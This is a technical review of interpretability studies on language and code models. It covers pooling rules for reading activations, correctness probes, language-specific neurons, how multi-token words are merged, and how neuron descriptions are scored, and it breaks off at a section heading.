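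Which token comes last depends on the prompt's wording. Some prompts asked the model to consider the code's correctness and ended with an unfinished sentence about it, so the last token came after the program. On BigCodeBench, directions learned from these prompts and read at the last token scored 63–69% when the test prompts had the same wording, but 37–55% when the test prompts were neutral.

The high scores for averaging on BigCodeBench are harder to interpret. The researchers learned the direction by pairing each benchmark's own solution with a failed attempt written by a language model. These programs differ in style as well as correctness, and an average over the whole response could pick up stylistic differences at every token. When the direction came from another dataset, MBPP+, the averaged scores on BigCodeBench fell from 71–75% to 36–41% for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. Last-token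 scores on HumanEval held up better with the same change. Qwen's rose from 74.5% to 79.1%, and Mistral's fell from 64.6% to 55.1%. This fits the stylistic explanation, but MBPP+ also resembles HumanEval more than it resembles BigCodeBench, which could produce the same pattern.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove the differences in style by making pairs of programs that differed only in one inserted bug. Averaged over models, prompts and both pooling rules, the resulting directions separated new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench. On the original task of choosing among four programs, these directions scored 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for the original directions. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%. The researchers interpret this to mean that distinguishing a program from a slightly damaged copy is a different task from judging independently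 written programs.

Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model, Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a description, three test cases and the comment `# Solution:`. They took features from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so a feature that predicts failure there can't be responding to a mistake in the program. It may instead reflect how difficult or unusual the problem is.

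They report that their best feature for predicting incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the fraction of alarms that are right, with recall, the fraction of failures that the method catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so by F1 the feature is no better than a rule that always answers "incorrect", which would have a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.82. The feature's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, was about 0.6, which is a weak signal given that guessing gives 0.5.

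Tahimic and Cheng also found a feature for predicting correct code, with an F1 of 0.504, and concluded that the model represents errors better than correctness. The difference in F1 between the two features mostly reflects how common failures are. Always answering "correct" would score about 0.46, so this feature improves on always giving the same answer by more than the error feature does. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6.

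They intervened on other features, chosen because they were active for a larger share of successful or failed problems. Adding the direction of one such feature to the model's hidden states fixed 4.04% of the failed programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Preventing the model from using this direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The broken programs often consisted of comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be needed for writing code in general, not specifically for writing correct code.

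In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) looked for bugs in finished code. They took pairs of buggy and repaired Java functions, extracted autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and kept the features whose values differed most between the two versions. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these features to tell buggy functions from repaired ones.

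Melo and colleagues report best F1 scores of 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on a Java version of HumanEval. They also report that their method outperformed three fine-tuned encoder models (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) and simpler classifiers based on word frequencies. Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so always answering "buggy" would give an F1 of 0.67. The method clearly beats that baseline on GitBug-Java and Defects4J but only matches it on HumanEval. The GitBug-Java score is quite uncertain because that dataset is the smallest, with 90 bugs, and holding out a fifth of it for testing gives only about 36 test functions.

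Melo and colleagues describe one activation vector per function, but they don't state which token it comes from or how they combined several tokens, which makes the result hard to interpret. In one of their examples, the repair only moves a slash in a URL inside an `if` statement. If they averaged over the function's tokens, a feature active at a single changed token would have little effect on the result, but if they took the maximum, it could have a large effect. If they used only the last token, the feature would have to reflect something that the model had carried forward from the bug to the end of the function.

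Programs too long for the model need another level of pooling. Higgins and Alvarez (2026), in *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization*, split programs into chunks and represented each chunk by its last token's vector or by the mean of its token vectors. They tuned this choice but don't report which option worked better. They then combined the chunk vectors with an LSTM, a small network that processes the chunks in order and learns what to keep.

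They also replaced the LSTM with a plain mean. This raised the error rate of all seven language models they tested at identifying which of 104 programming problems a program solves. The best model's error rate rose from 1.54% to 5.98%. Another task was to predict whether a program runs faster on a CPU or a GPU, using test programs from collections absent from the training data. The mean lowered every model's accuracy for an AMD graphics card and raised it for an NVIDIA one. CodeLlama-7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 75.3% to 66.2% for the AMD card and rose from 46.6% to 59.3% for the NVIDIA card. Higgins and Alvarez suspect that the LSTM overfitted the NVIDIA data. A learned pooling rule can preserve the order of the chunks, which a mean discards, but it needs enough training examples.

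### Counting over tokens or over programs

Studies of whole programming languages have to combine activations over many files, and they can weight either tokens or files equally. Suppose a neuron is active at every token of one 900-token Python file and at no token of nine other 100-token files. It is active at 50% of all tokens, but the average of the per-file percentages is 10%.

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for natural languages, counts tokens. For each language z, it estimates the probability p_z that a neuron's activation is above zero. It then divides these probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the results p′_z:

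LAPE = −Σ p′_z log p′_z

A low LAPE means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. If a neuron is active at 60% of Python tokens, 10% of Java tokens and 10% of Go tokens, the rescaled values are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and LAPE is 0.74. If the neuron were equally active in all three languages, LAPE would be 1.10.

Rates of 6%, 1% and 1% would also give 0.74, so LAPE needs a second condition to exclude neurons that are rarely active. Kargaran and colleagues applied the method to code and required a neuron to be active at more than 53% of tokens in at least one language for CodeLlama 7B, and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron that responded only to Python's `elif` would be specific to Python but would fail this condition. The method finds neurons that are active throughout a language's code, even if their activations are weak.

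Kargaran and colleagues looked for such neurons in 11 programming and markup languages and English. They set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's neurons usually harmed that language more than the others, but the difference was smaller for Java, C#, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama 7B, only removing the English neurons had a clearly selective effect. They suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons, possibly because of its heavy training on code.

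Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, proposed a different measure, the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score. It gives each neuron n a value for each code sample s and averages over the samples in a language's dataset D_L:

PLS(n, L) = average over s in D_L of |aₙ(s)| × |∂ℒ(s)/∂aₙ(s)|

Here ℒ(s) is the model's total prediction error on the sample, and the second factor measures how strongly a small change in the activation would affect that error. A neuron scores highly only if both its activation and its influence on the error are large. Yin and colleagues call a neuron specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other and it is among the top 1% of neurons.

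They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B by setting the selected neurons to zero and asking the model to write programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in the language whose neurons they zeroed, with three attempts per problem. The random sets are the same size as the PLS sets.

| Language | No neurons removed | LAPE neurons removed | PLS neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
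|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 49.4 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 46.3 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 34.8 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The PLS neurons matter more for writing working programs than the LAPE neurons do. Removing the 315 PLS neurons for Go almost eliminated correct Go solutions but barely changed the Python results. PLS neurons aren't always specific to one language, though. Removing the Python neurons also reduced the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, but the same kind of test hardly affected JavaScript in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the larger model in the study.

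Yin and colleagues conclude that measures based only on correlation, such as LAPE, are insufficient for finding language-specific neurons. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from counting samples instead of tokens, because PLS also accounts for activation strength and influence on the model's error, and uses a different selection rule. The studies also evaluate models differently. Kargaran and colleagues measured how well the model predicts existing code, which a model can still do fairly well even if it can no longer write a complete program that passes its tests.

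The PLS formula also uses a neuron's activation for a whole sample, but Yin and colleagues don't specify how they combined the activations at the sample's tokens. Suppose a sample has two tokens, a neuron's activation is 2 at both, and the derivatives of the error are 0.5 and −0.5. If we multiply the absolute values at each token and average the products, the score is 1. If we average the activations and the derivatives first, the derivatives cancel and the score is 0.

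## Where does a model represent a unit that spans several tokens?

The best way to read a phrase depends on where the model stores information about it. If the model gathers everything about `cart_items` at the last token, an analyst can read that token alone. Otherwise, averaging the activations of both tokens may work better. Most research on this question concerns English words, which tokenizers also split into pieces. Researchers use "detokenisation" to mean merging these pieces into a representation of the whole word.

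### Whole words at the last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took English words that have their own entry in Llama 2's vocabulary and split them artificially, for example "cats" into `ca` and `ts`. They compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vectors of all vocabulary entries, and counted a word as recovered if its own vector was the closest. In the 7B model, they recovered more than 80% of the words at layer 15 and 93.2% in at least one layer.

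Words that naturally take several tokens have no input vector of their own, so the researchers used the model as a decoder. They inserted the hidden state of a word's last token into a prompt to repeat a word twice, then checked whether the model wrote all of the original word's tokens. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64% of words. For 22.6% of words, hidden states from every layer failed. The model may not have merged those words' tokens, or it may represent the words in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out.

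The successes are ambiguous too, because the model could also write out the pieces from a hidden state that merely listed them. Another of their experiments suggests that the hidden state holds more than a list. They shuffled the pieces of real words to make nonwords and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to tell words from nonwords. Its accuracy was 89% at the last token but only 61% at the second-to-last, compared with 50% for guessing. The last position therefore carries information about whether the pieces form a word.

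In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes the hidden state at position t in one layer and predicts the token at position t + i, so i = 0 is the current token and i = −1 the previous one. The probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and names, but not at other tokens.

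In Kaplan's experiment, Llama-2-7b could often write out all of a unit's tokens from the last token's hidden state. The information seems to change into a form that a linear probe can't decode, so "erasure" may be too strong a word.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the probe gives to the correct token in layer 1, minus the same probability in layer 9. A large δ means that the token has become much harder to recover. The score is

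ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where t runs from p to q and i is −2 or −1. The sign s is +1 if position t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens fade while the tokens before it don't. For `cart_items`, at positions 4 and 5 of the example line, this becomes

ψ = [δ(5, 0) + δ(5, −1) − δ(5, −2) − δ(4, −1) − δ(4, −2)] / 5

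If the first two drops were 0.8 and 0.7 and the other three were 0.1 each, the score would be 0.24.

A sequence's score depends partly on the tokens before it. A two-token sequence can score above 0.4 only if those earlier tokens become easier to recover, because each of the two positive terms is at most 1. One of Llama-2-7b's highest scores was 0.716, for "storm" split into two tokens.

To list a model's "implicit vocabulary", the researchers divided documents into the highest-scoring non-overlapping sequences. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method gave about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names. The rest included longer expressions and chunks of code, which suggests the method might detect some phrases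 in programs, but it misses far too much to be used for finding them.

### How the pieces combine

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the mechanism in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They also split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so they could use the model's hidden state for the intact word as a reference. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between this reference and the hidden state at the last piece of the split word, both taken at Layer 30 (counting from zero).

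Some splits preserve the model's predictions much better than others. After `ad` and `vanced`, the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology". After `advance` and `d`, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the `d` were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

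Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece. For example, `po` and `or` reconstruct "poor" well (0.91), while `err` and `or` reconstruct "error" badly (0.48). Both splits end in `or`, so the difference must come from the first piece. Other pairs shared the first piece, such as `fo` and `lder` for "folder" (0.94) and `fo` and `od` for "food" (0.51).

For each pair, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run at the last piece, and let the failed run continue from there. This is called activation patching. They measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word:

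gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each term is a similarity to the reference for the successful word. When the pairs shared their last piece, copying the attention output in Layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful runs averaged 0.91, so copying closed 53% of the gap. Copying the same output from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

When the pairs shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output in Layer 1 closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP then combines this signal with the last piece. The attention effect was about eight times smaller for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so it isn't just what Layer 1 does with any two neighbouring tokens.

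Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of a discrete lookup, because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up or down. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it, so the effect of a looked-up word could fade just as smoothly.

Words that span more tokens need a few more layers. In pairs of words that differed only in the first token, the hidden state at the last position was enough to close 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token words and by Layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

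The positions between a word's first and last pieces help carry information about the first piece to the last position. Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states at these positions in a successful run with those from the failed run. Because both runs had the same tokens there, any harm at the last position had to come from lost information about the first piece. Canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. In five-token words, each position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step to the right. Replacing all the positions at once did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so the positions can partly compensate for each other.

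The two stages appeared in all twelve general-purpose models they tested. The six that use rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are, took 1 to 3 layers to close 80% of the gap for two-token words. The five with learned absolute positions took 5 to 10 layers, and BLOOM, which uses a third method, took 5.

In Llama2-7B's first layer, the activation at the second half of a split word reflects little beyond that half. A few layers later, the activation at the same position can represent the whole word. An analyst who reads a neuron at the last token of a unit therefore has to consider the neuron's layer.

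All of this holds for English words that the tokenizer could have encoded as one token. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same process applies to words that always take several tokens, as many identifiers do.

### What happens when the separate tokens are removed

Even if the last token represents the whole word, later layers may still use the other tokens. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this on English. Partway through the model, they replaced the vectors of a word's or phrase's tokens with a single pooled vector, so the remaining layers worked on a shorter sequence. They argue that this should do little harm if the model already treated the tokens as a unit.

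In their main task, the model had to name the term that matches a dictionary definition. They used only examples that the model had answered correctly before the change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some models lost when pooling happened a quarter of the way through.

| Model | Words, mean | Words, last token | Phrases, mean | Phrases, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 4.9 | 19.4 | 78.2 | 86.3 |
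| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 16.2 | 88.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama3-8B | 5.9 | 94.6 | not reported | not reported |

The researchers left out the phrase results for Gemma and Llama because the models' outputs had become unusable. They conclude that models compose meaning across many tokens and layers rather than at any particular layer. They also think the last-token pooling results challenge the common assumption that the last token summarises what came before it.

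The phrase results support this conclusion better than the word results do. In Llama3-8B, averaging the activations over each word lowered the score by 25.0 points near the input but by only 5.9 points a quarter of the way through the model, as we would expect if the model merges the pieces of words in its first few layers. But the same averaging lowered the score by 83.5 points in a task with very short prompts, which asked for a synonym of a single word.

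A control experiment also suggests that words act as units. The researchers grouped tokens at random instead of by word in three fine-tuned models. When tokens were merged a quarter of the way through Llama3-3B, accuracy averaged over four pooling rules was 68.9% with word groups and 39.0% with random groups. If the groups were of similar size, merging the tokens of one word loses less useful information than merging unrelated tokens. In another control, the researchers copied the pooled vector to every position of the word so that the sequence kept its length. Accuracy fell to 3.0%, which shows that shortening the sequence isn't the only cause of the lost accuracy.

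The loss of 94.6 points with last-token pooling is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Kaplan and colleagues added merged vectors for multi-token words to a model's vocabulary, and the model predicted Wikipedia text about as well as before. A single vector can therefore represent a multi-token word, at least when given as input.

One possible explanation is the special marker that the Llama and Gemma tokenizers put at the start of the text. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first position. If the grouping joined this marker to the first word, last-token pooling would delete it, while a mean would keep part of it. That would fit the much smaller losses in GPT-2 and Qwen, and the fact that grouping by word shortened the definitions by 9–10% for Gemma and Llama but only 3% for the other two. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by excluding the marker from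 the groups.

The ranking of the pooling rules also depends on depth. For phrases in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, last-token pooling lost 2.4 points and mean pooling lost 62.2. The model predicts from the vector at the final position, which last-token pooling leaves unchanged and mean pooling mixes with others. A small loss from last-token pooling at this depth therefore doesn't show that the last token of every phrase represents the whole phrase.

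### Merging subwords in models for code

Saad, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code*, carried out a similar experiment on code, mainly to save computation. They replaced the vectors of subwords that belong to one unit, such as an identifier, with a single vector. One version used the mean. The other learned a vector w and weighted each subword vector xⱼ by

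αⱼ = exp(w · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(w · xₖ)

where k runs over the subwords of the unit. The merged vector is the weighted sum of the subword vectors.

The units came from the tokenizer's record of which subwords belong to the same word, not from a parser. Some tokenizers separate words at punctuation before splitting them further, which would keep the parts of `cart_items` apart but could let those of `cartItems` merge.

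The researchers fine-tuned six models with and without merging. Three were encoders, which they used to find vulnerable C/C++ functions and to identify which of 104 problems a program solves. The other three were encoder-decoders, which translated Java into C#. Here are the results for vulnerability detection (F1) and translation (CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation), with merging directly after the input embeddings.

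| Model | Task | No merging | Mean | Learned weights | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | vulnerabilities | 93.86 | 91.69 | 92.04 | 15% |
| GraphCodeBERT | vulnerabilities | 94.40 | 92.66 | 92.99 | 15% |
| UniXcoder | vulnerabilities | 95.44 | 95.29 | 95.06 | 6% |
| CodeT5 (base) | translation | 68.49 | 70.96 | 70.69 | 1% |
| CodeT5+ (220M) | translation | 67.41 | 66.69 | 67.67 | 1% |
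| CodeT5+ (770M) | translation | 67.76 | 67.83 | 70.02 | 1% |

On the 104 problems, merging changed F1 by at most 0.22 points and reduced computation by up to 19%. The paper's abstract gives the largest loss on any task as 1.82 points, which is CodeBERT's loss with learned weights, but CodeBERT lost 2.17 points with the mean.

These losses are small, considering that merging happened before the model had processed any context. Merging later often helped. When merging used learned weights and came after layer 7, CodeBERT scored 93.79 on the vulnerability task, almost the same as without merging, but the reduction in computation shrank to about 6%. Translation scores depended less on the layer at which merging happened. CodeT5 (base) scored 72.65 when merging came after its first layer.

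Saad and colleagues fine-tuned every model with merging in place, so the models could learn to work with merged vectors. This is despite their presenting merging as a method that avoids retraining. Their results show that one vector per unit can be enough for these tasks, but do not show that the original models already represented identifiers that way. Aljaafari's team, by contrast, also tested models without fine-tuning, and their word-level losses were mostly larger.

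The study also leaves out decoder-only models, the type that most current code generators use, on the grounds that a model writing `myVariable` can't merge `my` with a subword it hasn't produced yet. This applies to code being generated but not to identifiers already complete in the prompt, so the same experiment could be run on those identifiers.

### Identifiers and whole statements

For identifiers, the English results make the last token a reasonable first choice if the neuron or feature comes from a layer after the tokens have been merged. Some evidence also suggests that later parts of a model use this position. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads that help copy meaningful text and attend to the ends of multi-token words. Feucht and colleagues also cite earlier work by Elhage and others, who found early-layer neurons that are active on the last tokens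 of multi-token words, and others that respond to LaTeX commands.

Evidence from code itself is thinner. Li and colleagues' layer analysis of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fits with merging but doesn't show where a name is represented.

Identifiers also differ from the words in these studies. Feucht and colleagues argue that a model needs to store "northeastern" as a unit because its tokens, `n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, have nothing to do with its meaning. The meaning of `cart_items` follows from its parts, so a model could represent them separately. Programmers also invent names all the time, and a model can't have stored a name that wasn't in its training data. Familiar names such as `isinstance` may therefore behave more like English words than new names do. It makes sense to compare the last token's activation with the mean across the name's tokens, for both familiar and new names, before choosing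 one.

No comparable evidence supports reading a whole statement from its last token. The closest evidence comes from English, where pooling phrases did far more damage than pooling words. A phrase in a definition differs from a statement in a program, but both have several meaningful parts that later text may refer to separately. For example, the body of a loop that starts with `for item in cart_items:` needs `item`, so a single vector for that line would have to preserve it.

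Models may still keep a summary of the line somewhere. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) finds that code models attend particularly to line breaks, and interprets these as anchor points that compress the line before them. A line break carries little information on its own, so this attention is hard to explain unless the line break holds information from elsewhere. But attention weights alone can't establish this. The first few tokens of the input also receive very high weights, but the paper links these to absolute position and sets the tokens aside.

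If line breaks hold summaries, pooling over the syntax tree would miss them. In Python's tree, a statement's range ends before the line break that follows it, so neither averaging over the statement's tokens nor taking its last token would include the line break. An analyst can check for summaries by reading the activations at the line break separately and testing whether they change when an earlier part of the line changes.

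## Why can one neuron receive two different descriptions?

Researchers usually work out what a neuron means from the texts that activate it most. They run a large collection of text through the model, rank the texts by the neuron's highest activation at any token, and keep the top few. They mark the tokens where the neuron is active, and a person or a language model then looks for a rule that covers the marked tokens. Because the ranking uses only each text's highest activation and the marks draw attention to single tokens, the procedure favours token-level descriptions.

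In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The researchers scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

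### How the examples shape the description

A reader who sees only the strongest token marked in each example can miss activity in the rest of a phrase, as with the invented neuron that peaked at `_items`. Marking every active token makes this activity easier to notice.

The instructions to the describing model may also affect the description. *NeuronScope* tells the model that neurons activate "on a word-by-word basis". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tells it that some neurons respond to a few specific words, while others are active on most or all words of a certain kind of sentence. The second prompt may make a phrase-level description more likely.

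The choice of examples also introduces error. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to describe each sparse autoencoder feature from 40 examples of 32 tokens. Using only the examples with the strongest activations often led to specific descriptions that didn't fit the weaker ones. Sampling evenly across activation strengths could produce descriptions that were too broad. The researchers also expect their method to miss features that depend on longer contexts. In code, 32 tokens may be only a few lines, so a feature that is active throughout a long loop body could be active at every token of an example that omits the start of the loop.

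Two proposed tests, fuzzing and detection, can reveal a description that fits the tokens but not their context. In fuzzing, a language model receives passages with marked tokens and uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on those tokens. In detection, it receives unmarked passages and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in them. Suppose a feature is active at `in`, but only in loop headers. The description "the word `in`" could do well on fuzzing if the incorrectly marked examples have marks on other words. It would do worse on detection, because it also fits passages such as `if item in cart_items:`, where the feature is inactive.

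### Comparing a keyword label with a phrase label

We can also compare two descriptions directly by turning each into a label that is 1 at the tokens it covers and 0 elsewhere. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activations such a label explains:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

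Here v holds the neuron's activations, y is the label, β is the fraction of tokens with y = 1, and σ² is the variance. The score is 1 if the activations are constant within each of the two groups of tokens, and 0 if the two groups have the same average activation.

Suppose ten tokens have these activations, where the third is a keyword and the third to sixth form a phrase:

0, 0, 4, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0

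The mean is 1 and the variance is 1.8. The keyword label puts the third token in one group, with no variance, and the other nine in a second group, with a variance of 0.89. The score is therefore

1 − (0.9 × 0.89) / 1.8 ≈ 0.56

The phrase label groups the activations 4, 2, 2 and 2, which have a variance of 0.75. The other six activations are all zero, so the score is

1 − (0.4 × 0.75) / 1.8 ≈ 0.83

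The keyword label explains about 56% of the variance and the phrase label about 83%, even though the keyword has the highest activation. If the keyword's activation rose above about 5.3 and the others stayed the same, the keyword label would explain more than the phrase label. Neither label captures the full pattern, which is activity throughout the phrase with a peak at the keyword. A label with three values, for the keyword, the rest of the phrase and everything else, would explain all of the variance.

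Many other scores first divide activations into active and inactive, and the threshold can then decide which description wins. One such score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens that are both active and covered by the label, divided by the number that are at least one of these. For the same ten tokens, the results are:

| Label | Variance explained | IoU, active above 0 | IoU, active above 3 |
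|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 56% | 0.25 | **1.00** |
| Phrase | **83%** | **1.00** | 0.25 |
| All ten tokens | 0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A high threshold has the same effect as looking only at the strongest activations.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores penalise descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They randomly removed half of the correct labels in one test and added extra labels in another. Only five scores passed both tests, including IoU and Pearson correlation. One score that failed was the fraction of strongly activating inputs that fit the description, which could give "code" a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to loops. Correlation also failed when calculated on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, a common way to save computation.

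For a label with two values, the variance-reduction score is the square of the Pearson correlation between the label and the activations. Labels that are too narrow or too broad therefore score lower, but squaring removes the sign, which shows whether the neuron is more or less active where the label applies.

### Token neurons that look like phrase detectors

The opposite error occurs when an analyst pools activations over phrases before comparing descriptions. Suppose 100 tokens of code contain ten calls of five tokens each. Every call contains one `(`, and no parentheses appear elsewhere. A neuron has an activation of 1 at every `(` and 0 at all other tokens.

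If we take the maximum activation over each call and over ten five-token stretches outside the calls, we get 1 for every call and 0 for every other stretch. The label "call" then explains all of the variance, and length bias can't be the reason, because all the stretches are equally long. Across the 100 individual tokens, however, "call" explains only 11% of the variance, while "opening parenthesis" explains 100%. We can therefore catch the mistake of labeling the neuron "call" by scoring both labels on individual tokens, or by testing the neuron on code such as `(a + b)`, which has a parenthesis but no call.

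Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that respond to the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. The most common type was active almost only when the current token was a particular word or part of a word. Most of these neurons were in the first two layers, and some responded differently to a word depending on whether it had a capital letter or leading space. In code, a neuron of this type could look like a detector of nested loops if it responded only to OpenCoder's separate token for an indented `for`, because it would be active mainly at loops inside other blocks.

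Other neurons respond to the previous token. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed one that was active roughly when the previous token contained a comma. They repeated their tests with every label moved one position to the right and found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6. These results come from general text, but they suggest a check for code. If a neuron is always active just after `for`, its top examples will mark tokens such as `item`, `line` and `i`, which look like loop variables. The header `for i, item in enumerate(cart_items):` separates the two explanations, because a loop-variable neuron should be active at both `i` and `item`, while a previous-token neuron should be active only at `i`.

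A neuron's activity may also predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that make a set of tokens less likely, including one that suppresses tokens containing an opening parenthesis. They noticed that these neurons are active far more often when the next token is in the set. If the parenthesis neuron behaved this way on code, it would often be active at the ends of function names, just before `(`. We might then describe it as a detector of function names based on its inputs, or as a suppressor of `(` based on its effect on the output, and both descriptions could be correct.

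Some neurons also respond to one token in a particular context. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose automatic description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. The model was given 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing this one neuron's activation could make the state's name the most likely answer, instead of its capital, for most of them. An adequate description of this neuron therefore needs both the word "is" and the context of state capitals. *ADAG* (2026), a later paper from the same team, uses separate prompts to describe what activates a neuron and which continuations it promotes.

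### Several explanations for one neuron

*NeuronScope* allows a neuron to have several descriptions from the start. One language model writes broad explanations from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and another splits those explanations into single conditions. An algorithm groups similar conditions, and the researchers keep one from each group. A language model then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, proposing eight versions each time and keeping the one with the highest score.

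A fine-tuned model predicts the neuron's activations on held-out texts from the explanation alone, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. The researchers applied the method to 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting the explanations raised the average score in every layer by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. If the final scores come from the same texts that the method used to choose between versions, some of this gain comes from selection.

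This score can distinguish a token description from a phrase description only if the correlation is computed over individual tokens. The paper's formula has one activation per text. If the score is computed that way, "the keyword `for`" and "a loop header" would lead to nearly the same predictions for code, because programs that contain one usually contain the other.

The earlier code neuron from Llama's layer 5 shows how the splitting works. The first stage produced three long explanations, which the method split into 16 conditions and then reduced to six explanations. Three of the six concern comments: the `#` that starts a Python comment, the first character of a comment line, and isolated symbols such as `#` or oddly placed double braces. The other three are the `+` that marks added lines in version control, faulty code, and unfinished code. The original explanations also included words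 such as "calculate", but the final six don't.

The braces may come from the marking of active tokens rather than from the code. The paper's examples put double braces around these tokens, as in `{{Select}}-Object`. If a neuron is active at a space or line break, the marked example will contain braces with nothing visible between them, and the describing model could easily treat them as a feature of the program. One of the 16 conditions mentions the `+` symbol with syntax such as `{{+}}`, which looks exactly like a marked plus sign. Repeating the analysis with a different marker would test this explanation.

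Another Llama neuron received three explanations that look like one behaviour described at different levels. The first is about tokens that access fields or attributes, the second about keywords such as "Select", "fields" and "part", and the third about function names and their parameters. Its examples include `Select` in `Select-Object` and `part` in `part=snippet,status,playlistId`. All of these could fit a neuron that responds to words introducing a choice of fields. *NeuronScope* treats the explanations as separate meanings, but different wording alone can't establish that. A better test would check whether each explanation predicts activations that the others miss.

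The study uses general language models and text from chat conversations and web pages. The code examples therefore illustrate how descriptions can go wrong, but they are not evidence about neurons in code models.

### Neurons that follow the rhythm of phrases

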